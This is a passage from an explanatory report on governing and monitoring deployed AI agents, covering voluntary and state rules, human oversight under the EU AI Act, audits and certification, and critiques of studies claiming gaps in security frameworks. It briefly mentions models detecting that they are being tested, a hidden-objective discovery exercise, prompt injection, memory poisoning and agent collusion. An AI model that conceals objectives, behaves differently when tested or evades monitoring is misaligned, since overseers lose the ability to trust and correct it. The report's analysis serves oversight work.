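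NIST's related project on agent identity is the furthest along. Biometric Update reports that the project's concept paper drew more than 600 responses and that the project will end with a practice guide based on demonstrations. MeriTalk reports that NIST is also considering changing its log management guidance to cover evidence from AI systems. Federal advice on what an agent's trace should contain is therefore still some way off. The incident practices of October 2026 are voluntary too.

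On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable. It also doesn't bind the thousands of companies that build or deploy agents with the signatories' models.

Some states have binding rules, but they cover either the largest model developers or particular uses:

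| Law | Who must act | What it requires once a system is in use | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most compute-intensive models, with extra duties for the largest companies | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; the largest companies also review their published safety framework every year | 1 January 2026 |
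| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's amendment to its Human Rights Act | Employers | Tell workers and applicants when AI plays a part in employment decisions, and don't use AI that has a discriminatory effect | 1 January 2026 |

The California and New York laws concern catastrophic harm, so they would not require a report about the refund agent. The Illinois rule applies to the hiring agent. It sets no monitoring schedule, but it prohibits discriminatory effects, even unintended ones, so an employer who never compares outcomes could break the law without knowing it. California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs.

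State law can change quickly. Colorado's original AI Act let companies defend themselves in court by showing that they followed NIST's AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, according to Dhiman.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is voluntary and written specifically for organizations that deploy agents. It recommends that they limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Its advice includes releasing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, and it covers how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, tool suppliers and users.

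For the refund agent, this voluntary framework is more useful than the AI Act's binding rules because it applies whether or not a use is listed as high-risk. But a shop that ignores the advice faces no penalty under the framework, and a customer can't tell whether the shop has followed it.

### Whether people can oversee an agent at its speed

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this assumes people can follow what an agent is doing in real time and can stop or reverse it. Agents may act too fast for people to follow or stop, and some of their actions cannot be reversed. An automatic stop mechanism needs triggers specified in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. Participants in NIST's workshop also worried that failures could unfold faster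 than responders can react.

The objection is correct for fast actions that nobody can undo. Suppose the hiring agent decides on 600 applications an hour and emails each applicant at once. If a recruiter takes 15 minutes to notice a fault and press the stop button, 150 people will already have received a decision. Asking her to approve each decision doesn't solve the problem, because she would have only six seconds per application. The evidence on approval fatigue suggests she would soon approve them by habit.

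But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider may build the measures into the system. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, is the only use for which the Act requires two people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. The vendor could have the hiring agent hold all rejections until the next morning. The recruiter would then have time to compare the day's outcomes, read a sample of applications and cancel the batch if something looked wrong. The agent could still read an application in seconds, because only the rejections would wait.

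This solution works for only some of the refund agent's actions. The shop can hold payments until the evening, but customers who ask a question expect an immediate answer, and the shop can't recall a reply that contains somebody else's address. Software has to block such messages, while people oversee the agent by choosing the limits, testing them and deciding when it may resume. It is uncertain whether an authority would accept this as effective oversight for a high-risk agent, because no harmonised standard for such oversight exists yet.

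Gardhouse and colleagues also claim that deployers don't have to carry out the oversight measures that providers design. This seems too strong, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Deployers must also assign competent people with the authority to act, though they have some freedom in how they organise this work. The greater danger is that a company gives an overseer training and the power to stop the system, then sends her more cases than anyone could read. The Act requires "necessary support" for overseers but sets no limit on their workload.

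### Internal review, audits, certificates and embedded evaluators

Companies assess their own compliance with most of these legal duties. The Act doesn't require a regulator's approval before release, and it requires an outside assessment only in limited cases. The hiring agent's vendor, for example, would normally check its own compliance. Several kinds of review could supplement these self-assessments.

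| Check | Independence | Access | When the findings expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Low, because the reviewers work for the company | Potentially everything, including traces, payments and staff | At the next important change, but reviewers can repeat the work daily |
| Outside audit | Higher, though the company usually chooses and pays the auditor | Whatever the contract allows | At the next important change, which may come long before the next audit |
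| Certification | Higher still if an accredited body applies a public standard | Documents, interviews and selected records | On a fixed date, even if the agent has changed |
| Evaluators inside a laboratory | They have another employer but depend on the laboratory for access | Potentially unreleased models and internal logs | Slowly, as long as they stay and can report freely |

Internal reviewers are essential because nobody else can read an agent's traces every day, but a company can dissolve their team. Papakonstantinou and colleagues mention that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. Outsiders may not learn that such a team has lost its influence until something goes wrong.

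In New York City, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. But a vendor could replace the model a week after the audit, and the results would then describe a tool the employer no longer uses.

Certificates can become outdated in the same way. Suppose a certificate for the agent itself followed the ISO/IEC 42001 timetable, with three years' validity and annual audits, and the vendor replaced the model every four months. The certificate would cover nine models, but auditors would see only three of them before renewal.

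In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. Such evaluators could see a problem in training that no outside auditor would find. They would need the right to publish without the company's approval, since it could otherwise release only the favourable findings. They would examine the company's models, so their work wouldn't show whether the shop's own agent reads the refund policy correctly.

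### The case for certification, and what there is to certify

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that buyers need independent certification because they can't tell careful companies from careless ones. Suppose two vendors offer the shop a "trustworthy" refund agent, and only one has paid for thorough testing. If the shop can't see the difference, it will choose the cheaper agent, and the careful vendor loses money. George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one.

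Investors seem to have the same difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% thought companies with strong responsible AI practices were more likely to prosper, but only 14% considered themselves good at assessing the risks. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because a company that publishes its agent's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids both risks. A certificate would let a careful vendor show that it is careful without publishing every weakness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this with certification in healthcare, sustainability and security, and want AI certificates to cover real outcomes.

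They also acknowledge the main objection, that current evaluation methods can't measure what such a certificate would certify. The usual tests examine a model before release instead of the whole system in use, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Existing audit tools tend to cover separate stages of a system's life. For agents, even the basic reliability measures are still changing; the formula for outcome consistency, for example, has been corrected. A general certificate of trustworthiness would therefore suggest more certainty than anyone has, and it would make a careless vendor that earned one harder to recognise.

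Certifiers could still certify narrower claims without a complete measure of trustworthiness. For example, a certificate for the refund agent might state that outside reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen tasks from October, all handled by configuration 41, and found no violations. By the earlier rule for clean samples, that supports an estimated violation rate below about 0.1% for that version and that month's requests. The certificate would expire when the model, tools or permissions changed. A second certificate could confirm that the payment service rejects forbidden refunds, which an auditor can test directly.

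Narrow certificates would need tests that vendors can't prepare for. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data hidden from their developers, ExecutiveGov reports. A certifier could do the same with refund requests, as long as it replaced them regularly. It would also have to publish exactly what it tested, because customers who see a seal on the shop's website may assume that it also covers fairness and privacy.

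## Judging whether a reported gap in the frameworks is real

Researchers and vendors often report that existing frameworks don't cover AI agents. An operator who accepts this without checking can waste a lot of effort. The shop might adopt a second framework when it lacked only a number, or wait years for a standard when its own payment service could have solved the problem. Part of the trouble is that people use "gap" both for a topic that one document leaves out and for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

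### Five questions about a missing item

A claim about a gap often contains several claims. The operator should split it into single claims, such as "the AI RMF gives no sample size for reviewing traces", and ask these questions about each one.

| Question | What a "yes" means | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the document cover the item under another name? | The wording differs | List the equivalent terms | In a "denial of wallet" attack, someone runs up the agent's bills. Security catalogues call this resource exhaustion |
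| Does the item lie outside the document's purpose? | The scope differs | Use another document | ISO/IEC 42001 sets no refund limit, because it governs how an organization manages its AI |
| Does the document require the result but leave the method open? | A detail is missing | Choose a method and a limit, and write them down | The AI RMF calls for monitoring after deployment, but not for a particular number of traces |
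| Is there no validated method? | Knowledge is missing | Do the research, and restrict the agent in the meantime | Nobody has shown that a single trust score predicts which agents will fail |
| Does a sound method exist that few operators use? | Practice is missing | Provide staff, money, training or a contractual duty | A formula from 1978 corrects the errors of an automated judge, but only if somebody applies it |

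A reported gap that is only a difference in wording or scope requires no new knowledge or safeguards. The gap is real if the method has been left open, hasn't been validated, or isn't being used. A new framework can close the first kind of gap by specifying a method, but it can't make up for missing validation and does little to get a published method used.

A reader can too easily dismiss a gap as outside a document's scope. ATLAS leaves out mistakes that involve no adversary, and the US guidance on control incidents leaves out minor ones. Both choices are reasonable, but neither document covers the misread delivery date. An operator should therefore check the scope of all the documents it relies on, because a problem that they all exclude is a real gap.

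### A score for 16 frameworks

In March 2026, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty tried to quantify the gap by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories. Their paper, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, was a response to a NIST request for information.

A generative AI model proposed about 1,700 threats by going through the components in an 86-chapter description of systems in which several agents work together. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI gave the threats an initial review, and those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope were removed or revised. The paper's abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes only this one reviewer.

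Each framework then received a score for each of the 193 threats: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate, indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. These are the results for four of the frameworks:

| Framework | Threats scored 2 or 3 | Threats scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security work | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| Generative AI toolkit of the US Defense Department's AI office | 62.2% | 4.7% |
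| ATFAA-SHIELD, a set of threats and controls for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

NIST's AI RMF came sixth, with 48.7% of threats scored 2 or 3.

Nguyen and colleagues count every threat scored 2 or 3 as covered, so most of this coverage is indirect. If only direct mitigations count, OWASP's gap grows from 35% of the threats to more than 85%, and ATLAS moves from fourth place to second. Either threshold can be reasonable. A company with its own security engineers can turn indirect guidance into a safeguard, but a small shop may need an explicit instruction to check each refund in the payment service.

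The scores also contradict the abstract's claim that "no reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category". OWASP's work covers 126 of the 193 threats, but if it covered no more than half of each category, it could cover at most 96. It also averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance. If it covered only half of those, it could average at most 2, even with a perfect 3 on each one it covered.

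The claim might hold if "coverage" meant a score of 3, but the published averages aren't enough to tell. It might also be a garbled version of a different finding about the average framework. A chart in the study shows that no category reaches a mean of 1.6 across all 16 frameworks, and according to its caption, 1.6 is the point where most frameworks give meaningful coverage. But a mean below 1.6 doesn't show that most frameworks lack such coverage. Memory poisoning, for example, has a mean of 1.578, which is what you would get if 57.8% of the scores were 2 and the rest were 1.

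The choice of threats matters at least as much as the threshold. The prompts required the AI model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models, to avoid repeating what NIST publications, including the AI RMF, cover. This makes sense for finding new threats, but leaving out what the AI RMF covers will make it look incomplete, so 48.7% is not the share of all agent threats that it addresses. The AI RMF still scored almost half, which suggests either that general guidance covers more than its critics think or that many of the threats are less new than intended.

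Every threat also has the same weight, however much harm it could do. Data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation have 34 entries each, and together they make up more than half of the list. Injection has only seven, or 3.6%, although it is the refund agent's most obvious security problem. Many of the other threats arise only when agents pass messages to each other, and the refund agent works alone.

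Nguyen and colleagues apply one scale to documents with different purposes. They score the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Strategy no higher than 2 on any threat, and explain that it provides the mandate for later technical documents rather than replacing them. Its low scores therefore reflect its scope. The department's AI cybersecurity guide has no control named after denial of wallet, but its controls on resource exhaustion and continuous monitoring apply to that threat, so the difference is one of wording.

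They also find no control in that guide for prompt injection from web pages. Whether this is a gap depends on what a control has to do. The payment service's check stops forbidden refunds without making the agent harder to fool. Someone looking for a control against injection would miss it, because catalogues list it under access enforcement. But the check doesn't stop an injection from making the agent write something false to a customer.

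A high coverage score can also hide a real gap. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) combines ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's AI RMF into one set of controls for AI in transport systems, and reports average coverage of 91.7%. The score gives a mandatory duty under the Act the same weight as a voluntary NIST item. The duties that the controls leave out include conformity assessment, registration and marking, which the Act generally requires before a provider may sell a high-risk system, so a company could match that average and still break the law by selling its product.

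The study of 16 frameworks is more useful for finding possible gaps than for measuring them. Non-determinism had the lowest average score, 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Nguyen and colleagues found no established catalogue of countermeasures for non-determinism in any of the frameworks. Methods for dealing with it do exist elsewhere, including the repeated trials in the shop's baseline test.

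### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues asked people what they lacked instead of scoring documents. They define a gap as an area that is under-explored or gets too little attention, so a gap can be an unsolved problem or an unused solution. They define a barrier as a known obstacle to good monitoring. They also collected open questions, and acknowledge that the three categories overlap. The table below sorts their main findings by what is missing.

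| What is missing | Challenges |
|---|---|
| An agreed method | Trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring; baselines, and thresholds for acting on a deviation; tools for comparing models |
| Knowledge | How to detect deceptive behaviour; how to measure benefits to people; how users and an AI system change each other's behaviour; how to follow the effects of open-weight models |
| Use of methods that exist | Usage data that organizations collect but don't study; few checks for violations of terms of service; high costs; too few qualified staff |
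| Access or incentives | Little visibility into models; little sharing of information; competitive pressure; few reasons to report incidents |

Poor access to data can make a good method useless. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The shop is in a similar position if its vendor keeps the traces to itself. A contract that gives the shop access to the traces can solve that problem, which no technical guide can do.

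Incentives and procedures are also obstacles. Participants pointed out that customers may not pay for monitoring features, and that an organization can take months to approve a field study. One participant asked how far anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

Some of the missing methods may already exist under other names. Rao and colleagues quote Kemell and colleagues, who suggest that useful methods may exist in "relevant research that is simply framed differently". They add that people who monitor AI may overlook work from other fields. An engineer who searches only for "agent monitoring" could miss both the cumulative sum and the correction for an automated judge's errors.

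The same applies to drift, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier. Statisticians have had good methods for detecting a change in a rate for decades, but using them requires labels showing which results were wrong. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who describe such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. For the refund agent, the main shortage is therefore of employees to read traces. Labels are harder to get for an agent that gives long medical or legal advice, because even experts may not know for months whether the advice was right.

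A question at a workshop is also weak evidence that no answer exists. One participant asked whether commercial monitoring tools were available and whether anyone had assessed them, which shows only that the participant didn't know of an assessment. Some answers have appeared since the workshops. For example, participants were unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and the US guidance of October 2026 now covers reports of control incidents.

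### Six common claims

The frameworks already call for continuous monitoring, so its reported absence is not a real gap. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a "static guardrail problem", in which people certify a system as responsible and then assume that its behaviour will stay aligned. Some organizations may well do this, but the frameworks don't tell them to. One of the AI RMF's outcomes is that an AI system's functionality and behaviour are "monitored when in production". Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data "actively and systematically" throughout the systems' lifetime. Banerjee and Raju, who propose a framework of their own, concede that the existing ones "explicitly treat AI risk management as an ongoing process".

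The frameworks leave open how and how often to monitor. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The answer matters to the shop because its change detector takes much longer to raise an alarm when employees review only a sample of tasks.

*The frameworks provide no runtime enforcement.* Khan and colleagues write that the AI Act "offers no runtime enforcement once agents interact with live environments". This is true in the sense that no law can itself intercept a payment, but the Act does require providers of high-risk systems to let a person halt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The AI RMF calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. SP 800-53 covers enforcement by software, which it calls access enforcement. The payment service's check is runtime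 enforcement because it runs on every refund before any money moves.

Cheng and colleagues claim more narrowly that existing frameworks "do not prescribe a unified runtime model" for an agent's growing autonomy. That is accurate, and they offer their own model as a complement. But an operator may not need a unified model. The shop limits refunds in one system, blocks messages in another and suspends the agent's account in a third. The shop could use a tested list of such controls for agents, but NIST hasn't yet published a draft of its agent overlays.

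*The frameworks contain no metrics for agents.* Khan and colleagues say that the functions in NIST's AI RMF lack operational metrics for tool-use safety, resistance to prompt injection and the detection of collusion between agents. They are right, but the AI RMF, like Article 9 of the AI Act, requires a result and deliberately leaves the details open. It asks organizations to choose metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks" and "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

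Whether a method exists depends on the metric. The shop's violation rate already covers tool-use safety, and planted attacks measure resistance to injection, though they give little evidence about attacks the shop didn't try. Collusion is much harder to measure, because each agent's trace may look harmless on its own.

The frameworks do consider interacting agents, despite claims that they ignore them, but operators will find few tested safeguards. OWASP's list includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. Monitoring under Article 72 must include, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". One of NIST's planned overlays is for multi-agent systems.

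The research is thin too. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven layers of an agent system and four timescales on which a threat can appear. Six of the 28 cells cover slow threats at the three highest layers (coordination between agents, the surrounding ecosystem and governance). An example would be false information that one agent stores today and another acts on next month. These six cells make up 21% of the grid but contain only 9 of Chu's 144 paper assignments (6.3%), which outnumber the papers because some fit more than one cell. Chu found no benchmark that evaluates slow threats at any layer.

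The exact numbers are less certain than the overall pattern. Chu sorted the papers alone and put doubtful cases in the lower layer and the faster timescale, which lowers the count of papers on slow threats at high layers. But Chu still found few such papers despite using looser admission rules for recent work on neglected topics, which should have raised the count, and their share stayed below 9% when Chu varied the assumptions. However, the search could miss work that doesn't use the word "agent", and it excluded most conference talks and vendor reports, where practitioners often publish defences first.

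Chu also found seven cells with no published defence. Only three of them contain documented attacks, so an operator should worry about those first. At least one empty cell, which combines the foundation model with attacks that persist across sessions, may partly result from the definitions. Chu counts an attack as persistent in this sense only if it writes to the agent's memory, which is a separate layer from the foundation model. An empty cell can therefore mean that researchers have overlooked a danger or that there is little to study.

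*There is no common definition of an incident.* This is true. Rao and colleagues cite one paper that calls "AI incident" a relatively new term without a clear definition, and another that found that each incident database uses its own criteria. The ISO standards that one researcher assessed also define "AI system" differently from the AI Act, so a certificate and a legal duty can cover different systems.

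The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. The shop's 37 overpayments were an incident under its own rules, but not a serious incident under the AI Act, and probably not a control incident either. The shop's accountants can use a report about $1,665 in refunds, but an authority concerned with deaths and discrimination can't, so a single definition would give one of them the wrong events.

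Nobody can add up or compare counts of events made under different definitions. Operators can fix this by recording the facts that each definition depends on: what the agent did, whether anyone instructed it, which safeguard failed, who suffered what harm, and when somebody noticed. They can then classify the same event under several definitions. Operators would need to agree on a form for these records, but they wouldn't need any new science.

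*There is no validated measure of trustworthiness over time.* This is the best supported of the six claims. NIST acknowledges in the AI RMF a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods for risk and trustworthiness". The framework also provides for risks "where metrics are not yet available". ISO/IEC's vocabulary includes verifiability in its definition of trustworthiness but doesn't supply a measurement.

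Operators can already measure some components of trustworthiness, such as an agent's violation rate. But nobody has shown that a measure combining them predicts how an agent will behave later, and the same is true of the single trust scores discussed earlier. Only data from many deployed agents could settle the question, so another framework that lists the same characteristics in a new order can't fill this gap.

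### When the critic has a remedy to offer

Many papers that report a gap go on to fill it. Khan and colleagues, who all work for IBM, list missing items such as signed action logs, sandboxes for agents and authorization while the agent runs, then present a framework that contains them. Cheng and colleagues find no unified runtime model and offer one. Banerjee and Raju find no probabilistic framework that jointly estimates risk by component, monitors interactions, regulates the system and gives formal guarantees, and their framework does all four.

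A gap defined by a combination of features is easy to find, because the longer the list, the less likely it is that any earlier work has them all. The combination matters only if the parts work better together than separately, which they sometimes do. For example, a shop's monitor that detects bad refunds is of little use unless someone connects it to a rule for restricting the agent. But the shop could write that rule in a sentence, without adopting a new framework.

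A paper's criticism of existing frameworks can be right even when the paper proposes its own remedy. People often notice a problem because they are working on a solution, and a research paper has to explain what it adds. A reader should check the criticism against the original document, since a short section on related work seldom describes a long standard fully. The reader should then look for evidence that the remedy works, because an untested framework may describe a gap accurately without closing it.

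The critics can fairly reply that general wording is useless to an operator who needs a threshold. Suppose the head of customer service arrives on Monday and sees eight rejected refunds since midnight, when two a day is normal. She can't work out from the instruction to monitor the system in production whether to pause the agent. A company that reviews 50 traces once a year could also claim to follow that instruction. Companies without a specialist are often the least able to work out the details, and Rao and colleagues report that hiring qualified people is a common difficulty. Khan and colleagues at least name things to count, such as the share of injections that the safeguards block.

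A single threshold for every agent would work poorly, though, because the acceptable rate depends on the harm. Participants in NIST's workshops likewise said that monitoring is specific to each use and that this makes standard tools hard to build.

A framework could specify the procedure and let each operator choose its own acceptable failure rate. It could require every operator to state the highest failure rate it will accept for each kind of harm, how many tasks it must review to detect a higher rate, and what it will do if it finds one. For small refunds, the shop might accept a failure rate of 0.5%, require 600 reviewed tasks without a violation, and go back to having employees approve refunds if the rate is too high. A hospital's answers would be much stricter. An auditor could check the arithmetic in both cases, then check the records to see whether each operator did what it had promised.
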